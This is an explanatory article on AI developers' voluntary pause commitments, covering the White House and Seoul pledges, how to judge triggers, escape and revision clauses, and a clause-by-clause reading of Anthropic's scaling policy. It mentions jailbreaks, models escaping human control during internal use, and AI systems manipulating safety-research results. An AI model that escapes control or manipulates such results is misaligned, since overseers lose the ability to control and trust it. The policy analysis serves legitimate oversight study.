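# How strong are AI developers' voluntary commitments to pause? Reading, comparing and summarising their conditions

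## What AI developers have promised, and where the promises came from

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey that METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, updates as the documents change.

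Most of these frameworks contain a pause commitment, a written promise to delay, pause or halt the development or release of a model under stated conditions. The conditions matter at least as much as the promise. A company may never have to pause, either because the conditions never arise or because the company itself judges that they have not.

### The if-then idea

Most pause commitments are based on the idea that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or pause work until it does. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons.

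Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. An AI model that could act as an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model. Karnofsky therefore starts from a model's ability to coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he gives rough figures for a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field, and says a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent.

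If a model has that ability, the developer must provide two safeguards. First, it may release the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people have often got round the refusals with carefully chosen dialogue (a "jailbreak"). Second, it must store the model's weights, the very large set of numbers the model consists of, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get at them, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs.

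Conditional promises are appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same one. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year expects strong safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the company to run some tests and otherwise continue as before.

The "if" names a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The three dangers METR found most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The wording varies a good deal even for one danger. In the texts that METR collected in December 2025, Anthropic's threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available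 in 2021. Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, asked whether a non-expert could synthesise a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. It is easiest to picture a model passing or failing Magic's test, because "significantly" and "meaningful" leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

Companies also cannot directly measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, most developers in 2024 relied on far easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that does well may be a long way from it too, or may have memorised similar questions during training. Testers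 can also miss an ability because they prompted the model poorly. To allow for this, some companies leave a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the ability is near. Under a voluntary promise, the company itself normally still decides what the tests suggest.

### Training a model, using it in-house and releasing it

Development means training and improving a model, and deployment means making it available to users. Internal deployment falls between the two. A company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run research, though the public may never have seen it.

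Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), in effect from 19 September 2023, gives a reason to distinguish promises about releasing a model from promises about training it and using it internally. Some risks come from active use of a model by customers or staff. Others come from merely having the model, because a thief might steal one that can help with weapons of mass destruction, or one might escape human control during internal use. A promise not to release a dangerous model does not protect against theft from the company's own servers, and it still allows the company to continue training and using the model.

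OpenAI's early framework could bar a model from release while allowing its training to continue. It graded models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in each category of risk. Under the rule quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model had to score "medium" or lower after safeguards to be deployed, but only "high" or lower to be developed further. OpenAI has since replaced that text. Anthropic's 2023 policy applied its deployment safeguards to internal use as well as to customers.

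All of these promises are voluntary, in that the companies chose to make them and wrote the terms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that voluntary measures usually carry no penalties for non-compliance and are often not monitored. A company can decline to take part, take part only partially, or keep its promises in ways that outsiders cannot verify. It can also gain a reputation for responsible conduct from the announcement alone, without changing anything.

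### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, which survives in a document archive as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presented them as a step on the way to legislation. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight promises. The companies would:

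- test their models through red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its dangers, with biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks among the subjects;
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish the capabilities and limitations of new models;
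- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight sets a threshold or mentions pausing. The preamble includes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, but the list that follows turns this duty into testing and reporting, without specifying what a company must do when a test goes badly. A company could find that its new model gave real help with a biological weapon, publish a responsible account of the finding, and release the model without breaking its promise to red-team.

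The commitments were also considerably limited in scope. Where the July text refers to particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that was catching up could release a new model below that threshold without the model-specific commitments applying to it. Eight more companies signed in September 2023. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model, so a new model that surpassed it would be covered even if it was behind the industry frontier. Apple joined in July 2024, as Wang and colleagues record, bringing the total to sixteen companies. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

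### Anthropic's first pause commitment

The move from promising tests to promising pauses came two months after the White House announcement. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had been advising developers on what it called responsible scaling policies. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Practices* describes such a policy as specifying what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. In the version of the proposal on its own site, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group hoped that adopting a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would recognise when to stop.

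Anthropic published its policy a week before that text appeared, and credited ARC Evals with the idea. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet useful enough to a wrongdoer. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

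Each level has its own safeguards, and Anthropic's central commitment was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet them. It would test for the next level every time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were designed to trigger early, with a margin of about sixfold in effective compute. If a test triggered and the safeguards for storing the model were missing, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume after putting the safeguards in place, or after establishing that the test had been too conservative and writing a better one. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

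When Anthropic (2023) announced the policy, it contrasted its commitment with the summer's promises. It committed not to deploy a level 3 model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, rather than just to run the tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic had adopted the policy alone, and its board could change the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance. The company has since revised the policy several times. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarises the 2023 promise as one "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

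### Seoul, and the twelve frameworks

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a version of this promise together by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, commits them to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They agreed to develop and deploy further only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below them.

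That commitment looks strong because it covers development as well as deployment and makes no exception for what competitors do. Its weakness is that each company sets the thresholds that trigger it, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its own model stays below them. The signatories also said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would explain any changes publicly.

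Each signatory of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and more organisations signed before then (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Not all of them published one. An undated version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral AI, Zhipu, Inflection and several others among those that had not yet done so. It also names NVIDIA, which has since published a framework.

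The twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both, and Cohere had neither. These counts cover whether a framework had such conditions, not how demanding they were, and some of the frameworks have since changed.

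### Why the strength of a promise matters

Legislators have begun to build on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a vague sentence in a company's policy can become a vague legal duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a framework.

People inside the companies have more practical reasons for needing to know what the commitments mean. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. A clear threshold makes that kind of planning possible. Anthropic also promised staff an anonymous way to report failures to follow the policy, which they can use only if the policy is definite enough to break.

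An AI developer's promises give rival firms evidence about how it will behave. A company that misjudges how strong a competitor's promise is may hold back for nothing or race needlessly. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems because they must solve them before moving on to the next model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that one company's specific commitment weakens the claim that such commitments are impractical. Karnofsky, however, did not expect promises alone to stop companies, in the long run, from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he warned that careful developers could lose ground to careless ones.

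The public mostly meets these commitments in headlines or one-line summaries, where "will pause if" easily becomes "will pause". Under Google DeepMind's framework as it stood in 2024, if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could therefore have kept its word by running the extra tests without pausing anything, a detail that a short summary can leave out. Reading any of these frameworks means establishing what a given sentence obliges the company to do, and when.

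## The parts of a pause commitment and how to judge its strength

A pause commitment is easier to judge once it has been taken apart. Suppose that an AI company published this promise, whose wording is imaginary:

> If our tests show that a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and our chief executive agrees, we will stop training that model until its safeguards hold up against expert attack. The pause will end after twelve months in any case. We may accept weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. Our board may amend this policy.

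This promise looks fairly strict at first. It has eight parts, though real companies may leave some out or put them in different places.

| Part | Question to ask | Answer for the imaginary promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must be true before the company owes anything? | A model can substantially help a novice, the chief executive agrees, and the safeguards are not yet good enough |
| Standard of evidence | How sure must the company be, and what happens if the tests are unclear? | Tests must "show" the ability, so unclear results do not stop work |
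| Decision-maker | Who decides that the trigger has occurred, and can anyone overrule them? | The chief executive, and nobody can |
| Required action and its scope | What has to stop, for which models, and what may continue? | Training of that one model stops |
| Safeguard standard | What must be in place before work resumes? | Safeguards that "hold up" against experts |
| Lapse condition | What ends the pause if the safeguards are never ready? | Twelve months passing |
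| Escape clause | When may the company lower its safeguards and still be following the policy? | When one competitor releases a comparable model without them |
| Revision clause | Who can rewrite the promise, and how quickly? | The board, with no notice |

The required action here is only to stop training the model. The company makes no promise about release, so it could stop training, sell the model as it stands, and keep its word. Because this gap is easy to miss, it helps to look for promises about training and release separately, as METR did in its count. A third possible action is withdrawing a model that people already use, which Stelling and colleagues call de-deployment.

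The standard of evidence matters most when test results are hard to interpret, which may be often. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky says he thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, a model might do well on biology questions, but nobody knows whether it could coach a novice through the laboratory work. A company that must pause when tests "show" that ability would continue training, while a company that must pause when tests "cannot rule out" the ability would stop, even though both use the same capability threshold. The company also needs evidence before it resumes. One method in the primer is to red-team the safeguards and accept them only if the attackers fail to get through.

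A lapse condition, an escape clause and a revision clause can each end a pause before the original safeguards are ready. A lapse condition ends the duty to pause. An escape clause lowers what the company must have in place, usually because of what someone else has done. Karnofsky suggested one for early adopters, which would let a company stop following its commitments if "some actor" not bound by such commitments was "close to building" more capable models. A single competitor would be enough, and the company would presumably judge for itself how close that competitor was. An escape clause can also appear far from the promise it qualifies. Anthropic's previous policy had one in a footnote that made all of its commitments conditional in principle, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

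A revision clause allows the company to change the promise itself. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky thought people should expect a completely new kind of risk management framework to change dramatically. That is a good reason to have a revision clause, but it does not settle how easy the clause should be to use. A company that must announce changes three months ahead has made a considerably stronger commitment than one that can amend its policy the same day a test goes badly.

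### Two meanings of "demanding"

"Demanding conditions" can mean two opposite things in a pause commitment. A trigger that is hard to satisfy makes the commitment weak because the company seldom has to pause, while a safeguard standard that is hard to satisfy makes it strong because the company stays paused for longer.

Demanding conditions weaken a commitment if they must be met before the developer pauses, and strengthen it if they must be met before the developer resumes. For example, an imaginary Company A will pause if a model can make a biological weapon with no human help and five outside experts unanimously agree that it can. It may resume once its staff have written a safety plan. This company will almost never pause, and could resume within days if it did. Company B will pause as soon as its tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice make such a weapon, and it may resume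 only after outside experts have spent three months failing to break the safeguards. It may have to pause early and for a long time. A journalist could accurately report that either company has set demanding conditions, so readers need to know which decision the conditions apply to.

Making a condition harder to meet weakens a pause commitment if the condition governs stopping, and strengthens it if the condition governs starting again. Lapse conditions and escape clauses count as conditions for starting again, so the commitment is stronger if they are difficult to use.

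Promises about things other than pausing can cause the same confusion. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, a heavily redacted risk report needs independent review only if the model is "highly capable". Williams and Freund call this a very high bar. Anthropic will therefore seldom have to get the review, though a high bar might sound strict.

A harder safeguard standard does not always make a promise stronger in practice. First, the company may be unable to meet the standard. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore asks whether the necessary science exists yet and whether anyone else has done what the company is promising. Second, a company facing very expensive safeguards has an incentive to avoid finding that it needs them, so a demanding standard can make the trigger harder to satisfy without any change to the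 trigger's wording. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting its policy, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause.

### "And", "or", "if" and "unless"

Adding a condition to a trigger with "and" means the company has to pause less often, because every condition must hold, while adding one with "or" means it has to pause more often. The effects are reversed in a safeguard standard, so "until the safeguards work and an auditor confirms it" usually means a longer pause than "until the safeguards work or an auditor approves an alternative".

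An "or" in the required action gives the company a choice. If it promises to "pause or carry out further tests", it can keep its promise by doing whichever is easier. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had an "or" of this kind.

A condition that "all competitors" agree to pause is a series of conditions joined by "and", one for each competitor. Suppose, for illustration, that a company will pause if all five of its competitors agree to pause too, and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If only one had to agree, the chance would be above 99.9 percent.

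An escape clause that applies if "any competitor" lacks adequate safeguards makes a promise weaker than one that applies only if "all competitors" lack them. If each of five competitors independently has an 80 percent chance of having adequate safeguards, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one lacks them and the company may lower its own. The chance that all five lack them is about 3 in 10,000. Counting more companies as competitors makes the "any" condition easier to meet and the "all" condition harder.

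The effect of changing "if" to "only if" depends on whether the company is talking about pausing or releasing a model. The two phrases are easy to mix up because "only" sounds firmer.

| Wording | If the safeguards are ready | If the safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| "We will release the model if its safeguards are ready" | The company must release it | No promise |
| "We will release the model only if its safeguards are ready" | The company may release it | The company must not release it |
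| "We will not release the model unless its safeguards are ready" | The company may release it | The company must not release it |
| "We will pause if the safeguards are not ready" | No promise | The company must pause |
| "We will pause only if the safeguards are not ready" | The company must not pause | The company may pause, but need not |

A promise to release a model "only if" its safeguards are ready is a strong commitment, because it rules out releasing the model without them. But a promise to pause "only if" the safeguards are not ready doesn't commit the developer to pausing, because it still allows the developer to continue when they are not ready.

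"Unless" usually introduces an exception, which adds another condition that must be met before the pause applies. If a developer has committed to pause when its safeguards are not ready, adding "unless a competitor is ahead of us" changes the commitment to "we will pause if our safeguards are not ready and no competitor is ahead of us".

"Unless" can also make a promise stronger by requiring a pause when nobody is sure. If a company's tests of its safeguards are inconclusive, it must pause under "we will pause unless we have shown that our safeguards are adequate" but may carry on under "we will pause if we find that our safeguards are inadequate".

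### From "will" to "may"

A simple way to grade the verb in a promise is to ask what the company would have to do to break it. From strongest to weakest:

1. "We will pause." The company breaks this promise by carrying on.
2. "We will require adequate safeguards." This is as strong as "will pause" if the company adds "before training continues". If it sets no deadline, it can keep working while it builds the safeguards.
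3. "We intend to pause." This describes the company's plans on the day it wrote the sentence. If it later changes its mind, it can say that the statement was true at the time.
4. "We would strongly consider pausing." The company can keep this promise by holding a meeting and deciding to continue. "Strongly" adds emphasis, but no outsider could check how strongly the company considered anything.
5. "We may pause." Nothing the company does could break this.

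Other words can move a promise up or down the list. "We will pause if we consider it appropriate" begins with "will" but commits the company to little more than "we may pause". In an escape clause, "may" weakens the whole promise, because a company that "may lower its safeguards" has given itself a permission it would not otherwise have had.

Stelling and colleagues say that most frameworks use discretionary language for pausing, and they score "we may consider" below "we will". Companies also change their wording between versions. For example, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 used "would" for commitments where its August 2025 version uses "may".

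Some flexibility is reasonable because nobody yet knows which safety practices will work best, and a company that has committed to a poor test may have to waste effort on it or break its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording can suit a document meant mainly to help a company develop its own practices. They also note that outside auditors can check what a company does even if its public promises are vague. But wording such as "may" is of very little use to someone who wants to predict whether the company will pause, or to show afterwards that it should have.

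### How often a promise applies

Suppose a company has promised to pause if it builds a model that reaches its capability threshold and the safeguards are not ready. To use invented numbers, there is a 30 percent chance that it will build such a model over the next two years. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that the safeguards will not be ready.

The promise then requires the company to pause in 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, or 15 percent of cases. A competitor condition would require the company to pause only if every rival with a comparable model agrees to pause too. If they all agree one time in ten, the company has to pause in 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent of cases. The added condition makes a required pause one-tenth as likely, even though the dangerous ability and the required safeguards are the same.

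The calculation is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. The 50 percent has to be the chance that safeguards are not ready in cases where the model reaches the threshold, which may differ a lot from the chance that they are not ready in general. A company will probably be unprepared for an ability that arrives sooner than it expected. If that raises the 50 percent to 80 percent, the promise binds in 24 percent of cases. But a company that expected the ability might have only a 20 percent chance of being unprepared, and the promise would then bind in 6 percent of cases.

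The competitor condition may also depend on the other two. A serious accident could make the whole industry more willing to pause around the time the company's own model reaches the threshold. If rivals then agreed 30 percent of the time, the promise would bind in 4.5 percent of cases. In a close race they might agree only 2 percent of the time, and the promise would bind in 0.3 percent of cases. If we know only that rivals would agree in 10 percent of cases overall, the promise could bind in anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of cases, depending on how often their agreement coincides with the company's need to pause. Adding the competitor condition can never raise the figure above the original 15 percent.

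The example also assumes that the company notices when a model reaches the threshold and admits it. If that happens only 80 percent of the time, the original 15 percent falls to 12 percent.

Nobody knows the real probabilities anywhere near this precisely, but the comparison is still useful because it does not depend on the first two numbers. If rivals agree one time in ten when the other conditions hold, the competitor condition makes the promise apply a tenth as often, whatever the chance of reaching the threshold.

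### Frequency, cost and the chance of keeping the promise

The strength of a promise depends on how often it applies, how much the company gives up when it does, and how likely the company is to keep it. How much the company gives up depends mostly on what has to stop and for how long. Delaying one release by a month while training continues is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on the company's best model for a year.

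Multiplying the three together gives the average delay, but this can make very different promises seem about equally strong. Using invented numbers again, suppose that one promise applies in 15 percent of cases, requires a six-month pause, and has a 40 percent chance of being kept. Another applies in 1.5 percent of cases, requires a two-year pause, and has a 90 percent chance of being kept. The average delay is about 11 days for the first and 10 days for the second.

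But they are weak for different reasons. Under the six-month promise, the company owes a pause but fails to carry it out in 9 percent of cases, so better outside checking could make a real difference. This happens in only 0.15 percent of cases under the two-year promise, so checking would hardly matter. To strengthen that promise, the company would need to make its trigger easier to satisfy. The average doesn't show this difference, so it is better to keep the three quantities separate.

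The wording of a promise gives some idea of how often it applies and what the company would give up to keep it, but much less idea of whether the company will keep it. To judge that, Alaga and colleagues suggest looking at how the company is run. They ask whether it is clear who is responsible for carrying out the framework, whether those people have a reason to comply, whether anyone monitors their compliance, and whether they can work without interference from, for example, the product team. A company may also do more in private than it promises in public, so a weak promise does not prove that its safety work is poor.

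A company is less likely to keep a promise to pause if the pause would be expensive. But breaking the promise can also harm the company. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually have paused under its earlier policy, but they think the promise still mattered, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted significant public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. So even a promise that a company would probably break can make it more reluctant to go ahead.

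### Promises that work without a pause

An important objection to judging a promise by how often it applies is that a company that must pause if its safeguards are not ready has a strong reason to get them ready. If it succeeds, it never pauses, and the promise may have worked better than if it had led to a long and expensive halt.

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky claimed this as one of the main benefits of conditional promises, because a company can plan and staff its safeguards before it needs them. The invented numbers from earlier show how much difference this could make. Without a promise, the company has a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards in 15 percent of cases, and we assume it always goes ahead. If the promise leads it to prepare, and its chance of being unready falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, the 15 percent falls to 3 percent. If it then keeps its promise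 to pause in half of those cases, it goes ahead unsafely in 1.5 percent of all cases.

The promise has cut unsafe cases from 15 percent to 1.5 percent. Of that 13.5-point fall, 12 points come from better preparation and 1.5 from pausing. Someone who looked only at how often the promise applied would see a fall from 15 percent to 3 percent and might conclude that the promise was weak. The objection is therefore right about promises that seldom apply because the safeguards are ready. A fairer measure of what such a promise demands is how often it would apply if the company had made no special effort to prepare.

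There is some evidence that promises can have this effect. Besides Anthropic's reported heavy hiring, Williams and Freund cite Karnofsky's account of how much effort the level 3 protections took under the old policy. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy, and neither shows how much Anthropic would have done without the promise. A company has other reasons to protect its models, such as keeping them from rivals.

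The defence that a pause commitment encourages preparation is also much weaker if a competitor condition means the commitment seldom applies. A manager deciding whether to hire a security team a year early has a strong case for doing so if being unready means a twelve-month pause. If the company has to pause only when every rival agrees, and that happens one time in ten, the expected delay from being unready is about five weeks, and the manager may reasonably spend the money elsewhere. If the chance of being unready then falls only from 50 percent to 45 percent, and the model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, the company will have a dangerous model without adequate safeguards in 13.5 percent of cases and will have to pause in 1.35 percent.

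Pause commitments could also be useful by giving legislators something to copy. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky said that his writing on conditional commitments had counted on them leading to policy action, rather than on companies pausing voluntarily. On that view, a commitment could succeed without itself causing a pause or extra preparation, as long as it led to a law that did. But that is no reason to expect the company to pause before such a law passes.

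Anyone who claims that a pause commitment worked even though the company never paused should be able to show that a model reached or came close to the threshold, and that the safeguards were ready in time. Evidence that the company began building them earlier because of the commitment would strengthen the claim. If no model came near the threshold, the absence of a pause is not evidence either way. If a model reached it and the company went ahead without the safeguards because a rival had not agreed to stop, the commitment did not prevent the situation it was meant to prevent.

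## Anthropic's pause conditions, read clause by clause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause commitment it had kept since 2023 with one that depends mostly on what its rivals do. The current text is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. It still appeared current in November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page later than an August risk report.

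### "Below acceptable levels": versions 1.0 to 2.2

Anthropic's original promise required safeguards before training or deployment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes these safeguards as measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This is a standard of absolute risk, meaning the danger from Anthropic's own models regardless of what other companies' models can do.

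"Acceptable" is vague on its own, but the rest of the policy made it more specific through capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. Under an earlier 2.x text, Anthropic could deploy or store a model if either the model was far enough below the thresholds, or it had passed one but Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Because the rule covered storage, it applied to unreleased models too.

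Anthropic's headline promise stayed the same through version 2.2, but what it had to do to keep that promise changed considerably. According to the changelog, version 2.0 (October 2024) replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so an unclear result counted against going ahead. It also removed the sixfold safety margin and let six months of improvements accumulate between full assessments, up from three. Early signs that a model could copy itself and operate alone no longer put the model at level 3, and led only to more testing and faster preparation.

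Version 2.1 (March 2025) dropped the promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Under version 2.2 (May 2025), the level 3 security standard no longer had to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, some of them persuasive. For example, it had found that testing every three months led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. But someone who checked only whether Anthropic still promised "adequate safeguards" would have missed all of these changes.

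### The escape clause

The early versions also had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened. In version 1.0 it applied only in an "extreme emergency". By version 2.2 it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

Competitors with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry, unlike extreme emergencies, which are rare by definition. Anthropic needed to find only one such competitor before it could lower its own requirements. If it did not know what its rivals were doing, the original duty still applied.

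Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise away key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself. Anthropic gives the same impression in version 3.4, where it describes the earlier commitment as having applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates the old promise, because the escape clause depended on what other developers did.

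### Where the duty to delay went in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The rewritten policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

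The duty to delay now appears in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". It consists of three scenarios. The table gives them from version 3.4.

| Scenario | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Required action | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon do so | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The argument is ready, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
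| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Delay development and deployment as needed until Anthropic's own highly capable models match or exceed the competitors' reduction of risk | Anthropic matches them, as far as it can tell |
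| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" | Make a significant effort to match it, with no necessary delay | No delay to end |

**Anthropic in the lead.** Part of this trigger is fairly easy to satisfy, because the promise covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as one it has already built. But Anthropic also needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it is hard to prove that several secretive companies are not about to build one. If the evidence is mixed, Anthropic does not have to delay.

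Once a delay begins, the safeguard standard is demanding. Anthropic needs a strong argument "along the lines of" its recommendations for the industry, which for models at this level cover a great deal:

- no user, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights;
- malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive, get no significant help towards causing one;
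- the models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

Anthropic expects the first of these to need security at about level four on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. It also asks for very high standards of evidence, because by this stage AI systems might be doing much of the safety research and could manipulate the results.

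The lapse condition removes much of that strength. Anthropic must delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A delay requires clear evidence about competitors to begin, but Anthropic can end it without such evidence once it no longer believes it has that lead, and may then continue without the argument.

Delaying also tends to end the duty to delay, because competitors catch up while Anthropic waits. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, regards any lead over two months as significant, and needs a year to finish its safeguards. If competitors continue at the same speed, the duty ends after about four months, with eight months of safety work left. The longest delay the promise can require is therefore roughly the length of the lead, however dangerous the model is.

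**Competitors have strong safety measures.** A competitor can meet this condition while training its next model at full speed, provided that it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Competitors do not have to pause or agree to anything, so this scenario is not a promise to pause if everyone else pauses. Competitors a long way behind are not considered until they are about to build a highly capable model.

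The trigger refers to all such competitors, so the duty does not apply if even one company near the front has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess. Anthropic has to match its competitors' safeguards rather than reach a fixed level. That standard may still be quite high, because the scenario applies only if the competitors' own arguments are strong. Appendix A has no separate lapse condition for this scenario. But if a competitor with weak safeguards caught up during a delay, the trigger would no longer be met, and the natural reading is that the duty would end.

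**General upleveling** is the only scenario that does not mention highly capable models, so it could apply today. If a competitor published a much better way to detect jailbreaks that Anthropic could copy cheaply, for instance, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. But Anthropic adds that it "will not necessarily delay" development or deployment, so this scenario should not be counted among the conditions under which it has promised to pause.

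### What happens when Anthropic does not know

Anthropic acknowledges that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement. This matters more than it did before 2026, because the old and new policies handle missing information in opposite ways. The table covers the case where a model has reached the relevant threshold without adequate safeguards.

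| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Safeguards required | Delay required until the argument is ready or the lead has gone |
| Every rival that is close has strong safeguards | Safeguards required | Delay required until Anthropic matches them |
| One rival that is close has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | No delay required |
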